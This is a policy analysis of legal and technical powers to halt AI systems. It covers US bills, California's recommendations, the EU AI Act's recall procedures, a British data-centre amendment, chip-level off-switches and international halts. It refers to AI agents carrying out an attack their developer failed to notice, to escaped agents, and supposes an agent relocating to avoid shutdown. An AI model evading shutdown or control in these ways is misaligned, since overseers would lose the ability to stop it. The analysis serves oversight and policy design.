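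Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the four outside advisers, among them Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI and legal systems. They propose that the state set safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors.

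State officials would use the shutdown power when a company refuses to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This lets the people who know the system act first. But in July OpenAI failed to realise what its agents were doing, rather than refusing to stop them. A law based on the recommendations would also need to deal with companies that are slow or mistaken.

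The recommendations improve on the federal bill in two respects. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, so somebody might discover before an emergency that a company has lost track of its copies. They would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. A report on the alert of 27 June would then have been due on 29 June, twelve days before the attack began, if the expanded definition of an incident covered the alert.

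The independence of the testing also matters. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them, according to CalMatters. Under the recommendations, the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that companies don't choose their own.

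A shutdown ordered by a state might not reach far enough. California's order against Cruise, for instance, applied only within the state. A developer could probably block users in California more easily than Anthropic could sort its users by nationality. But blocking those users would do little to stop an escaped agent, which can attack a computer in California from anywhere.

The recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them, and legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Newsom is about to leave office, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

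### Kennedy's emergency button and other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch but would let the developer decide when to use it. The weakness of this approach is that a developer may choose not to use the switch. OpenAI could have stopped its test on 27 June but let it run.

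On Wednesday 16 September, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent for the bill, a shortcut that any one senator can stop by objecting, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Press reports of the bill's progress are confusing. On 15 September *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) expected its introduction the next day, and by 17 September Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that the Senate had blocked it. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* says that Paul "officially killed" the attempt, but his objection defeated only the fast track. The Senate didn't vote the bill down, and Kennedy could still try the ordinary route.

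Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the technology first. Kennedy, who admits that his bill is imperfect, rejected this as another delay.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to find and control AI agents. Organisations would get guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. The bill wouldn't give anyone a new power to order a halt, but organisations need to know which agents they are running before they can stop them.

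Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July with four other representatives. WLRN reports that it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill suits worries like those about Fable 5 better than the AI Kill Switch Act does, because officials could act before harm occurs. It would also give them more room to act on a mistaken prediction.

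| Proposal | Who could order a halt | What would justify it | Latest reported stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already occurred | In a House committee |
| Frontier Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgement | Fast track blocked on 16 September |
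| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody new | Not applicable | Announced; not formally introduced by 16 September |
| California's recommendations | State officials, if the company refuses to act | An emergency | Awaiting legislation |

None of the four federal bills appears to have become law by December 2026. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass his bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Support for it has grown. The legislation tracker PolicyRisk lists eleven cosponsors by 5 October, two of them Republicans, but no roll-call votes. Everett and Gold (2026) concluded in mid-September, in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that there was essentially no chance of action before the midterm elections. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which members would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

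### What critics object to

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers have left three things dangerously unclear: who would order a shutdown, what it would stop and what would justify it. Lieu replies that his bill gives the federal government "clear authority and process". His bill is clear about who decides, because it names one official. But the proposals name different people, and if several became law, a developer could face separate orders from two federal departments and a state.

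The effect of a shutdown is much less clear. The law professor Thinh Nguyen, quoted in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, points out that the program running an agent can be very short and can switch models. If OpenAI cuts it off, it can switch to an Anthropic model and then to a Chinese one. An order to one developer under the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't prevent this. Nguyen thinks that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a halt. That may be so, but revoking the agent's accounts would often limit the damage with far less disruption.

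Supporters answer the complaint about triggers by pointing to the graduated response, which matches the government's measures to the severity of the incident. This limits how drastic an order can be, but a company still can't tell from it which unintended goals are serious enough to trigger an order. The critics are therefore right that the loss-of-control definition needs narrowing.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was unlikely to be able to use the powers in such a bill quickly in a real intrusion and far more likely to misuse them. He sees a mandatory switch for a communications technology as a particular danger to free speech. Reason compares the bill to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because of similar fears.

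The sponsors' best answer is that the government has already shut down two models, through what they call in their press release an awkward use of export law. A procedure with deadlines and a right to go to court would improve on Lutnick's letter. But the bill would add a new power without limiting the old one, so it only partly addresses Thierer's objection. The expiry date and written reasons that Perez wants would make abuse harder.

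Reason also calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. That claim is hard to defend, because the date on the text shows that its drafters had finished this version before the attack became public.

Paul objected to Kennedy's bill because of the disruption it could cause. He warned that a broad mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. The thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt most such programs from its duties, but exempt programs would still stop working if they depended on a model that the government halted. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses.

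The bill partly addresses this by requiring CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rule, along with measures such as moving a service to a backup. But the Secretary wouldn't expressly have to weigh that risk when issuing an order, because the order has to be proportionate only to the incident. The company would notify its users after the order arrived, which is too late for a hospital that needs a substitute at once. Adding disruption to the proportionality test would be a simple fix.

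Thierer also worries that companies might meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing on safety, which he calls a "false baseline of safety". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, replies in the sponsors' press release that no law currently guarantees that a developer can shut down its system. A weak minimum is probably better than none, but Thierer's worry is reasonable here because a company could claim to comply without ever testing its switch. California's demonstration requirement would reduce that risk.

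He also fears that American companies would fall behind foreign rivals outside the law's reach. He thinks this happened with commercial drones, where years of approvals let China take over the market. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in the same press release that developers who can stop their agents will "ship faster" and win customers. Neither offers much evidence, and the drone comparison is poor because the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't require a company to get approval before releasing a model. A developer's costs would come mainly from maintaining the switch and from mistaken orders.

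## The European Union's powers to suspend, withdraw and recall

The European Union already has a law of the kind that Congress and California are debating. Its AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems much like other products that governments can order off the market. A national authority can ban a dangerous system in its own country, and the other member states may then have to ban it too. The European Commission can act against the large models that AI systems are built on. No authority appears to have announced a halt under the Act by December 2026, but many of the duties that could lead to one don't apply yet.

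### Powers that started before the duties

The strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those employers use to choose among job applicants. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the Union postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their authorities, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

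| Part of the Act | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Bans on the most harmful practices | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| National authorities' power to stop a system; the Commission's power over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Stop button, suspension and correction for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
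| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The annotated *Article 79* and *Article 93* on artificialintelligenceact.eu give August 2026 as the date for the two powers. Until December 2027, an authority that examines a hiring system will have few duties to check it against, apart from the bans on practices such as inferring employees' emotions.

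Many systems will be exempt from the duties even after that. A high-risk system on sale before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to new copies of the same type and model. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Companies therefore have a reason to leave old designs unchanged, even when they could improve them.

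### One employer and its stop button

Suppose that in January 2028 a Dutch company starts selling a new hiring system built on another firm's model. The system ranks job applicants and marks down anyone with a gap in their employment, which mostly hurts women returning from parental leave. A Belgian retailer uses it, and on 1 March a rejected applicant complains to the retailer.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider (the Act's term for the developer) can build this measure into the system or leave the deployer to arrange it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

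The personnel officer who reads the complaint can ignore the ranking and interview the applicant. If she suspects that the system is treating other parents the same way, it isn't clear that she has the authority to stop it. Under *Article 26*, the retailer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it can organise that oversight as it likes. It could let her overrule individual rankings but allow only a director who never sees the complaints to use the stop button.

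The Act doesn't define a safe state either. If the system stops before it produces a shortlist, the applicants wait unless the retailer has staff who can read their applications. Stopping it also doesn't help the people it has already rejected.

The retailer has a separate duty to suspend its use of the system if it has "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices product safety) and either the provider or the distributor. This is the Act's clearest halting duty because it doesn't depend on an official's order. But the Act doesn't specify how much evidence counts as a reason. One complaint about a career gap probably isn't enough, though ten similar ones might be. The Act also sets no conditions for resuming use, so the retailer could switch the system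 back on as soon as the provider said the fault was fixed.

The retailer may also have a duty to report. The definition of a serious incident in *Article 3* includes a breach of Union law protecting fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring could qualify.

### From the provider to a national ban

The retailer's suspension protects only its own applicants. The provider has to act to protect applicants elsewhere. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate".

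Under the Act, a withdrawal stops a system from being supplied to new customers. A recall returns it to the provider, takes it out of service or disables it for customers who already have it. Withdrawing the hiring system would leave it running at every employer that had already bought it. Only a recall would halt it for all customers, and then only within the Union.

The provider chooses first among these measures and has a commercial reason to prefer a correction. That may be the right choice if the penalty for career gaps is a single setting. But the Act doesn't expressly require the provider to disable the system while it works on the correction.

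The applicant can also complain to the Belgian authority. Under *Article 79*, the authority must evaluate the system once it has "sufficient reason" to consider it a risk. If the system breaches the Act, the authority must require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the provider doesn't do enough, the authority must take provisional measures, such as a national ban or a recall.

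The timetable below assumes that the authority takes about a month to open its evaluation and ten weeks to complete it, and that everyone then uses the full time allowed.

| Date | Event | Limit set by the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April 2028 | Belgian authority opens an evaluation | None |
| 12 June 2028 | It finds a breach and orders a correction | None |
| 3 July 2028 | The correction fails; Belgium bans the system and notifies the Commission and other countries | 15 working days |
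| 3 October 2028 | If nobody has objected, the ban counts as justified | Three months from notification |
| 3 January 2029 | If there was an objection, the Commission decides | Six months from notification |

The evaluation could be the slowest step, because it has no deadline. Judging whether a ranking system discriminates may require data from many employers, so ten weeks could be too short an estimate.

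### From one country to the rest of the Union

If nobody objects to the Belgian ban, the other countries' authorities must take appropriate measures without undue delay. If another authority objects, or the Commission thinks the ban breaks Union law, the Commission evaluates it. Under *Article 81*, every member state must restrict the system if the Commission finds the ban justified, and Belgium must lift the ban if the Commission finds it unjustified. For practices the Act prohibits outright, the time for objections falls to 30 days and the time for the Commission's decision to 60.

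Suppose the system ranks 10,000 applicants a week outside Belgium. It could rank about 130,000 more between the Belgian ban and 3 October, or about 260,000 by 3 January. These are worst-case figures, because the provider has to correct every affected system it supplies in the Union, wherever the complaint came from, and other authorities can open their own cases. But a provider that disputes the Belgian finding may well refuse to correct them.

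Each country takes its own measure, as in the worldwide grounding of the 737 MAX, but if one country's measure is justified, Union law obliges the others to act too. They can choose a measure other than a recall, such as a withdrawal, which is the Act's own example and could leave existing customers running the system.

The rules for returning a system to service are just as vague. Belgium's notice to the other countries must include the duration of its ban, but Article 79 doesn't specify what the provider has to show before the ban ends. The obvious condition is compliance with the Act, but providers of hiring systems normally assess that themselves. Unless the authority asks for more, the company that missed the fault could certify that it had fixed it.

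Even if a provider proves that its high-risk system meets every requirement of the Act, *Article 82* lets authorities require action if the system still presents a risk.

The procedure protects the provider from an arbitrary order. Under the Union's general rules on product surveillance, an authority must give the exact grounds for its decision and explain how to challenge it. It must normally hear the provider first, except in an emergency, when it can hold the hearing afterwards. The American government gave Anthropic no such grounds when it restricted Fable 5.

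Which authority decides also depends on who built the system. If the same company built the hiring system and the model underneath it, the Commission's AI Office would supervise that company, while the Belgian authority would continue to supervise the retailer. The Belgian authority could ask the AI Office to investigate, but might wait four months to learn whether it would. The AI Office can enforce its decisions with daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. A company could afford to hold out for quite a while at that rate, although it would also risk a separate fine.

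### Recalling a general-purpose model

The Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 93, it "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring such a request.

The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. Oddly, the wording lets it request a recall, which is a more severe measure, whenever it considers the request "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still want strong evidence for a recall, because Union law requires measures to be proportionate. The Commission may also discuss the problem with the provider first and accept binding commitments instead.

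The Act defines the recall of an AI system but not of a model. For a model that runs on its developer's servers, a recall presumably means refusing requests sent from within the Union, including those that come through cloud resellers. A recall couldn't reach copies of published weights.

The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before they reach the market. The power therefore wouldn't have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, even if the attack had come after 2 August, but it could have covered GPT-5.6 Sol.

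The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that supply the Union, but its market bans and recalls apply only within the Union. If the Commission had ordered Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic could have blocked users in the Union and kept serving everyone else.

### What two Italian orders reached

Italy has tried using data-protection law to halt AI systems within its territory. On 30 March 2023 its data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages.

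OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. In April the Garante published conditions for its return, including that OpenAI explain how it used people's data and let them object. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. The Garante had specified what OpenAI needed to do and by when, which is more than the AI Act requires of an authority that bans a system.

The order stopped ChatGPT in Italy, but the service kept running in the rest of the Union, and Italians could still reach it with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. OpenAI's technology also remained available in Italy through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model.

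The Garante had less leverage over the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 30 January 2025 it ordered the two companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the Garante that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which kept new users from downloading it but didn't remove it from anyone's phone. The order also couldn't stop anyone in Italy with suitable computers from running DeepSeek's R1 model without sending the company any data, because DeepSeek had published the model's weights ten days earlier.

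Both orders worked best where a company wanted to keep doing business in Italy. They were much faster than the AI Act's procedure is likely to be. Data-protection law applies alongside the Act, so in the hiring example a data-protection authority might be able to restrict the use of applicants' data while the Belgian evaluation continued.

### Whose job it is to press the button

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which Perez cites, is clearer than the EU's stop-button rule about who can order a halt and on what grounds. It provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. The head of a central government agency can request one to prevent urgent danger to someone's life or body, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. The Korean provision is also narrower, since discrimination in hiring wouldn't normally put anyone in physical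 danger. The "good cause" exception also lets a company dispute a request during an emergency.

There is a decent case for the EU's open wording. The same article covers systems that rank job applicants, where a stop mostly delays a decision, and systems that help doctors treat patients, where a stop at the wrong moment could injure someone. A single rule on who should stop a system, and when, would suit some deployers badly, and deployers usually know better than legislators what a safe stop requires.

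Perez criticises the Act for requiring a stop button without settling who may press it, when, or who is accountable if nobody does. Of the forty AI laws, standards and policies he surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covers coordination, what to preserve and when to resume. He is slightly too harsh about who may press the button, because deployers must at least assign someone to oversight. But that person, like many human reviewers, may be able to reject a recommendation without being able to stop the system.

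The Act could let deployers choose their own arrangements but require each to record who can stop the system, on what evidence, and who must approve a restart. The July amendments require the Commission to issue guidelines on deployers' duties and human oversight, so the Commission could recommend such records without a new law. Member states could go further for workplaces, because the Act lets them adopt rules or allow collective agreements that protect workers better, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For example, a Belgian union could negotiate a right for staff representatives to suspend a system that ranks employees for promotion. It is less certain that such an agreement could also protect job applicants, who aren't yet employees.

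## Stopping the computers: data centres, chips and published weights

A recall order achieves little if the developer refuses to obey it, has gone out of business or doesn't know where its copies are. The authorities would then have to deal with whoever runs the computers. Perez would give the authorities emergency power to order those operators to stop the computers. This would usually interrupt other work on the same computers, and it would only be possible for machines that somebody can find.

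### A British proposal to shut down data centres

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed such a power for Britain as an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. Parliament's page for the amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), lists eleven co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and an independent.

The amendment would have allowed regulations that let a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have had to give Parliament the reasons for an order within seven days of making it.

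The full text is in Hansard's record of the Commons debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Data-centre operators would have had to install whatever equipment a shutdown required, set up a secure channel for the minister's orders and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, they would have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent another. Breaking these rules would have been a crime, and the minister could have closed the premises of an operator suspected of breaking them. The British text is better than the American AI Kill Switch Act on drills and restarting, because the American act doesn't expressly require drills and sets no conditions for restarting.

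The text is less clear on appeals. An operator could have asked the High Court to cancel or change the minister's enforcement measures, such as closing premises, and to award compensation. But the text doesn't mention this right for the original shutdown order.

The amendment also covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had only a few users, so a similar attack launched from a London data centre might not have counted as an emergency.

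The amendment probably failed. The Commons discussed it with dozens of others on 16 June 2026, and by late August the bill had reached the House of Lords. In a list of Lords amendments that UK Parliament published on 26 August, the provisions on national-security directions are still clause 43, as they were in committee in February (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026). Sobel's clause would most naturally have been inserted before them, which would have raised their number.

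### Who else uses the machines

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, told MPs in the same debate that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market, according to the competition regulator. The tax authority and the National Health Service have multi-year agreements that tie them to these clouds. She has asked for years how much the government depends on the two companies, but the government doesn't track this. A minister who closed one of their data centres might not know which public services would stop working.

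If a large data centre were closed to stop a malfunctioning model, a hospital could lose patient records stored in the same building, and a bank could lose the ability to authorise payments. Sobel's amendment counted large-scale disruption to essential services as a catastrophic risk, but it did not expressly require the minister to compare the danger from the model with the disruption a closure could cause.

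Stopping only the AI system would be much less disruptive, and the amendment allowed for that, but the operator would have to know which machines were running it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the engineer Samar Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor or control AI through its hardware. He notes that cloud companies already record which chips each customer rents and for how long, and can suspend an account. But those records don't show exactly what the customer is running. If the operator can't identify the right account quickly, it may have to close the whole building.

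Some data centres specialise in AI, as Sobel pointed out in the debate. Closing one would probably leave most ordinary databases running, but it would cut off any hospital or bank that relied on a model running there.

### Chips that need permission to run

Governments can't close a data centre they don't know about, and an "off" signal can't reach a chip that someone has hidden and disconnected from the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore reverses the default, so that a chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, would each control a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or routing data. The process has five steps:

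1. When someone switches the chip on, every block starts with a usage allowance of zero.
2. Each block generates a long random number, and the chip's owner sends these numbers to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each number with a secret key and returns the signature as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature using a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the block raises its allowance.
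5. Each operation that the block handles uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops working, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The authoriser halts the chip by no longer signing licences. The owner can't reuse an old licence, because it matches only the random number it was issued for. Petrie calculates that after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

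Attackers would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working parts beside them, whereas they usually need to find only one weakness. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

He would mix several designs on each chip in case one had a flaw. One design uses no cryptography. A block stores 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must supply 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper could know about half the secret bits, but would still have to guess about 25 of the 50. Trying all 2<sup>25</sup> combinations at one guess a second would take about a year.

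The halt would be slow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop legitimate users. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so it could have ended before the licences expired. The allowance also counts operations instead of hours, so a lightly used chip could run for longer. Shorter licences would speed up a halt, but would also make a network failure more likely to stop a hospital's machines. The design is therefore much better for stopping a stolen model that runs for months in a hidden data centre than for stopping an attack in progress.

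Withholding licences also stops everything else running on the chip. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular models or approved tasks, which would let an authoriser stop one model without affecting other users.

### What stands in the way

Ansari considers hardware off-switches technically plausible but says no working prototype exists. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the switches would then take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

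Chips sold before then wouldn't have the switch. Petrie cites a finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, chips without one would supply only a sixteenth of the total after 40 months. But except for any that had worn out, those older chips would still provide as much computing power as they did at the start, enough to run a great many copies of today's models.

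Software could provide a weaker switch sooner. Petrie has also proposed a version that uses the security hardware already in chips, though an attacker would need to defeat only one mechanism. Ansari describes a similar scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells a product that unlocks features of its processors in much the same way.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would leave enough room for protection against physical attacks, such as disturbing the voltage to make a block skip its check. There may be room for larger blocks, since 10,000 blocks with five times as many transistors each would take up only 2.5% of an H100. A more serious problem is that nobody has built the blocks and tested them against such attacks. Ansari thinks the protection could still be useful if it made cheating cost more than complying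 and left evidence when a government tampered with its own chips.

The keys would be an obvious target. A thief who copied them could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys.

Countries that import chips have reason to distrust whoever can switch the chips off. In the debate on Sobel's amendment, one MP mentioned Norway and Denmark's discovery that hundreds of buses imported from China had kill switches. Many governments would have the same worry about the United States if it controlled the licences for their AI chips. Petrie's plan also can't work without the leading chip designers, and Nvidia publicly opposed built-in kill switches in 2025, partly because hackers could exploit them.

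A group of governments could share control, but the rule for approving a licence also determines how easily they can halt the chips. If all five members had to approve every licence, any one of them could shut the chips down by refusing, which makes a halt easy to abuse. If three approvals were enough, a halt would need three refusals, which could be hard to get in an emergency.

### Weights that nobody can recall

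A developer that hosts its own model can refuse requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't control copies of published or stolen weights. Ansari notes that nobody else can recall or patch those copies either, and that anyone can remove or forge the data showing where a copy came from. The largest models take up terabytes, which may make a theft easier to notice, but a one-terabyte file downloads in a little over two hours on a fast one-gigabit-per-second connection.

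The remaining measures make a copied model harder to get or to run:

- **Hosting sites** can delete the file. This stops new downloads from that site, but people who already have the weights can keep using them or upload them elsewhere.
- **Cloud companies** can refuse to run the model or suspend the customer's account. They already have the means to do so, but the customer may move to a provider in another country or use private machines.
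- **Large clusters** of chips are hard to hide. Electricity use and heat can reveal a big data centre, but they can't show whether it is running AI or a climate simulation.

Most of the monitoring methods in Ansari's review are designed to detect training, the process of creating a model. In cooperative data centres, software has recognised training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. To halt a model, the authorities would have to find copies that are answering requests, and a dangerous model may then look much like a harmless one. These measures are therefore most useful against a model that needs a large cluster to run. A small model can run on privately owned computers, and the authorities could probably only slow its spread.

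### The chance of stopping every copy

Even a very reliable order to stop can fail to halt every copy of a model that runs in many places. If a model runs at 100 independent sites and the order works 99% of the time at each, the chance that all of them stop is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, and on average one site keeps running.

| Reliability at each site | All of 10 sites stop | All of 100 sites stop | All of 1,000 sites stop |
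| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Stopping a faulty lending model at 99 of 100 sites would prevent most of the harm. But if an agent can copy itself, or someone is deliberately spreading the weights, one surviving copy may be enough to restart the system elsewhere.

Suppose someone checks which sites are still running and repeats the order there. The chance that a given site fails to stop both times is 1% of 1%, so the chance of stopping all 100 rises from 37% to 99%. This assumes the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Repeating the order won't help if an operator never installed the shutdown equipment, and it is much better to find that out in a drill.

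The assumption that sites fail independently hides other problems. If every site receives its order through the same system, and that system fails 1% of the time, there is a 1% chance that none of them stops. With independent failures, that chance is practically zero. If 99 sites always comply and the last is run by a thief who always refuses, average reliability is still 99%, but the chance of stopping them all is zero. An agent that notices other copies shutting down might also move to new machines before the order reaches it.

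### A halt agreed between countries

Stopping copies in several countries would require their governments to cooperate. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the ability to halt dangerous AI worldwide an "Off Switch". They work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI.

Their paper lists questions that researchers still need to answer. Among other things, they ask whether an American president could halt AI development tomorrow, and what he could do about development abroad. They also ask whether a new institution should run the switch, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and how to stop hackers or a misaligned AI from using it against other systems. They ask, too, how widely AI can spread before a worldwide halt becomes infeasible. A halt might be impossible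 once someone has published the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

Some parts of an agreement wouldn't have to wait for new chips. Ansari considers inspections of data centres feasible now and thinks a registry of advanced chips could follow soon. But inspections take a lot of work and don't provide continuous monitoring. The nuclear agency operates with the consent of its member countries and can't switch off their reactors remotely, so a similar agency for AI wouldn't by itself provide an off switch.

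A few companies make the most advanced chips, so the governments that regulate them have the leverage to require new safeguards. Ansari estimates that this leverage could fade by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view, so chips with off-switches might become common only just in time, or too late. Developers are also learning to train models without one large cluster. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections.

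### RAND's last resorts

If an uncontrolled AI had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be extreme. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three of them for RAND, an American research organisation. He considered only measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against an imminent catastrophe.

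The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that it could take about 150 detonations to cover even a tenth of the world's land with strong enough pulses. Computers in data centres might survive because the buildings would shield them, while damage to power grids could leave people less able to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

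A global internet shutdown would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate, but it would also cut off essential services. Vermeer doubts that a shutdown would fully work, because the internet has many alternative routes and no single place to turn it off.

His third option is to release another AI to hunt down the first or compete with it for computing resources. This could do less damage elsewhere, but the technology is speculative and people might lose control of the second AI too. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable and that governments should plan together before a crisis. His study is preliminary and leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which he thinks would probably be an important part of any response.

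Governments would also need to know whose AI they were dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was responsible emerged as key to shaping the international response. Hugging Face disclosed the real attack on its systems without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

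## Who should hold the power to halt

Someone must have the authority to use even a reliable off-switch. Governments have long given officials that authority over factories and refineries, and Perez describes three degrees of it. Under American workplace-safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, only warn the employer and workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue an order itself, valid for up to sixty days, when suing first isn't practicable. The European Union's Seveso Directive, which grew out of a 1976 chemical release in Seveso, Italy, requires member states to prohibit a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

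Requiring officials to get a court order first gives a company the best protection against their mistakes, but it is slow, and a judge may want more proof than officials have in an emergency. An American court normally grants a preliminary injunction only if it finds that irreparable harm is likely, and the Supreme Court has held that a possibility of harm isn't enough. The FAA could well have failed that test when it grounded the 737 MAX, because it acted on the possibility that two crashes shared a cause.

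The sixty-day order looks better suited to AI. An agency could halt a model the same day, and the deadline would force it to justify a longer halt to somebody else. Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 had no such deadline.

A mandatory prohibition stops officials from giving a powerful company one more chance. But if it applies only when a plant's safety measures are seriously deficient, an official who wants to keep the plant open can decline to call them that. The condition that triggers the prohibition therefore has to be easy to check. For AI, legislators could use a shutdown drill, and a developer that failed to show it could shut its model down would have to withdraw the model until it passed.

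Under a Vietnamese law in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall an AI system after a serious incident, and government agencies can themselves require a temporary suspension. Perez considers the law's division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law he surveyed. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, however, it applies mostly after an incident has happened.

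### Staff who can recommend a halt

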